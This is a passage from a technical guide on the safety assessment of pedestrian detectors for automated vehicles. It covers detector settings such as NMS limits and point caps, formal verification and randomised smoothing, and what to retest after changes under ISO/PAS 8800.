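| NMS limit (all but DETR and one-to-one YOLO heads) | One of two people close together disappears | Pairs with controlled overlap | Log of deleted boxes, with misses by overlap |
| Choice of output head (YOLO) | Export switches to a head nobody tested | Same images before and after export | Box-by-box comparison and the exact model file |
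| Range and height limits (PointPillars, PV-RCNN) | People far ahead or uphill are cut off | People beyond the limit and on slopes | Configuration file and a map of the area covered |
| Caps on pillars and points (PointPillars) | Random discarding removes a person's points | Repeated runs on the busiest scans | Share of scans over the cap and misses in them |
| Keypoints and proposals (PV-RCNN) | A person gets too few keypoints or no proposal | Small people in large, busy scenes | Keypoints and proposals per person |
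| Number of queries (DETR) | People go missing in large groups | Groups of increasing size | Miss rate by group size |
| Confidence threshold (all) | Missed people or needless braking | Separate drives for each distance and weather | Misses and false alarms, with upper bounds |

The list is only a starting point. SMIRK's worst losses came from the safety cage, which would not appear in a table of YOLOv5 settings. The engineer should add a row for every rule applied between the sensor and the brakes.

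### Do explicit rules help or hurt?

Some engineers will prefer a detector with anchors and NMS because an assessor can read these rules, predict where they will fail and change them. *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (2020), for example, replaces NMS near the car with "non-max-inclusion", which merges overlapping boxes into one large box instead of deleting all but the best.

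In the earlier example of two pedestrians and three boxes, NMS with a limit of 0.5 kept only person A's box. Non-max-inclusion would output one box from pixel 386 to pixel 468, covering both people. It follows from the rule that the merged box contains every box that went into it. The planner would still receive one object instead of two, and the larger box could cause needless braking, but the planner would no longer treat the space person B occupies as empty road.

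The opposing argument is that each rule adds a way for the detector to fail. NMS can discard correct detections of people in crowds, and PointPillars' range limit excludes people who are farther away. A setting that suits one city may be wrong in another. On this view, removing a rule would remove a hazard, along with its row in the table.

Removing a rule such as non-maximum suppression (NMS) can move the choice elsewhere. *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (2023) explores whether calibrated scores that account for duplicates could replace NMS. Calibrating those scores still requires a rule for which boxes count as correct, and the paper uses a minimum IoU of 0.5. In DETR, the choice moves to the matching costs, whose effects are harder to predict.

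SMIRK supports both sides. The cage, an explicit rule added for safety, made the system miss far more nearby pedestrians. But because it was a separate step, the testers could compare results with and without it, and that comparison makes it possible to trace the problem with the construction worker. Explicit rules therefore help a safety case if engineers measure what each one removes. An NMS limit copied from a default configuration, with no log of deleted boxes, has the disadvantages of an explicit rule and few of the benefits.

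### What mathematicians can prove about a detector

Testing shows how a network behaves only on the images tested. Formal verification aims to prove that a network's output stays acceptable for every image in a defined set, such as all versions of a photograph in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Many tools replace each pixel with a range of values, then calculate the range of possible outputs from each layer in turn.

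These ranges tend to become too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a tool that treats the two terms separately gets a range from −1 to 1.

Box overlap causes the same problem. Suppose a tool has proved that each side of a 50 × 100 pixel pedestrian box will move by no more than 5 pixels. The smallest possible overlap with the true box is 40 × 90 = 3,600 square pixels, and the largest possible predicted box is 60 × 110 = 6,600. Combining these gives an IoU of 3,600 / (6,600 + 5,000 − 3,600) = 0.45, below the usual minimum of 0.5. But no single box can produce both values, and the true worst case is the smallest box, with an IoU of 0.72.

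*VerifIoU* (2024) addresses this by calculating tighter bounds on the IoU as a whole. It verifies networks that predict a single box, including one that locates a runway, and leaves NMS and YOLO for future work.

*LipSSD* (2026) lists further difficulties that arise with full detectors: the varying number of boxes, the box coordinates, the confidence threshold and NMS. A tiny change in scores can alter the order in which NMS processes boxes, and ten boxes have 3.6 million possible orders. Transformers can avoid NMS, but attention multiplies numbers that all depend on the image and passes them through an exponential, which makes the ranges of possible values harder to bound. Hungarian matching is not an obstacle because DETR uses it only in training.

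The test problems for verification tools are still small. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), which covers the latest competition, describes a cut-down YOLOv2 with an input of 52 × 52 pixels, about 150 times fewer than a 640 × 640 image. The tools have to prove that at least one box still reports the right object with enough confidence. The proof covers the raw output, before NMS, so it doesn't guarantee that the box reaches the planner.

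The competition's vision transformers classify 32 × 32-pixel images and have two or three layers, while DETR has twelve. *ROSAR* (2024), which studies sonar detectors, calls verification infeasible in most cases for real detectors such as YOLOX.

Randomised smoothing works on full-size detectors, but gives a weaker kind of guarantee. *Detection as Regression* (2020) runs an unmodified detector on many copies of an image with random noise and takes the median of each box coordinate. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and someone alters the original image by a total of ε, the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values. The median then has to stay between two percentiles of the original results:

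Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ε = σ/2, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If they put a car's left edge at pixels 396 and 404, no change of that size can move the median outside this range, apart from a small sampling error. The method certifies a box as correct if even the worst box within such ranges overlaps the true one enough.

The guarantee covers only tiny changes to the image. With σ at a quarter of the full brightness range, the limit ε is 0.125. Making every value in a 640 × 640 colour image one step brighter, on a scale of 0 to 255, is a change of 4.3. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a barely visible brightening of the whole image, let alone rain or a dirty lens.

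Smoothing is also slow, which *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the method's main weakness. A detector that takes 10 milliseconds per image would need 10 seconds to process 1,000 noisy copies one after another.

For now, engineers can prove useful facts about the simple parts around a detector, such as a merging rule or a cap on the number of boxes, but they have to rely on tests to support the claim that the network itself recognises pedestrians.

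### What to repeat after a change

Abbaspour and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 8800 requires a new approval before a modified AI system returns to the road. The amount of testing needed for approval depends on the change.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retraining or a new architecture | All detector and system tests, with new thresholds, recalibration and conformal margins |
| NMS limit or confidence threshold | Replay of saved boxes, then tests of crowds, false alarms, tracking and braking |
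| Export software, precision or chip | Box-by-box comparison, running time and repeatability |
| Position of a camera or scanner | Tests by distance and height, on new recordings, and probably retraining |
| New roads, speeds or weather | The hazard analysis, data requirements and tests for the new conditions |

Retraining requires more new evidence than any other change because it can alter any detection, even if the average score improves. Old recordings are still useful for checking whether known failures have returned. But once developers use the misses in a verification set to improve the detector, that set no longer provides independent evidence, and engineers need to test the detector on new encounters.

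Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence from a passed test. A detector whose miss rate is exactly at the unacceptable limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a team retrains it ten times without making it safer and runs a fresh test each time, the chance that at least one version passes is 40%. The safety case should therefore report every failed attempt as well as the one that passed.
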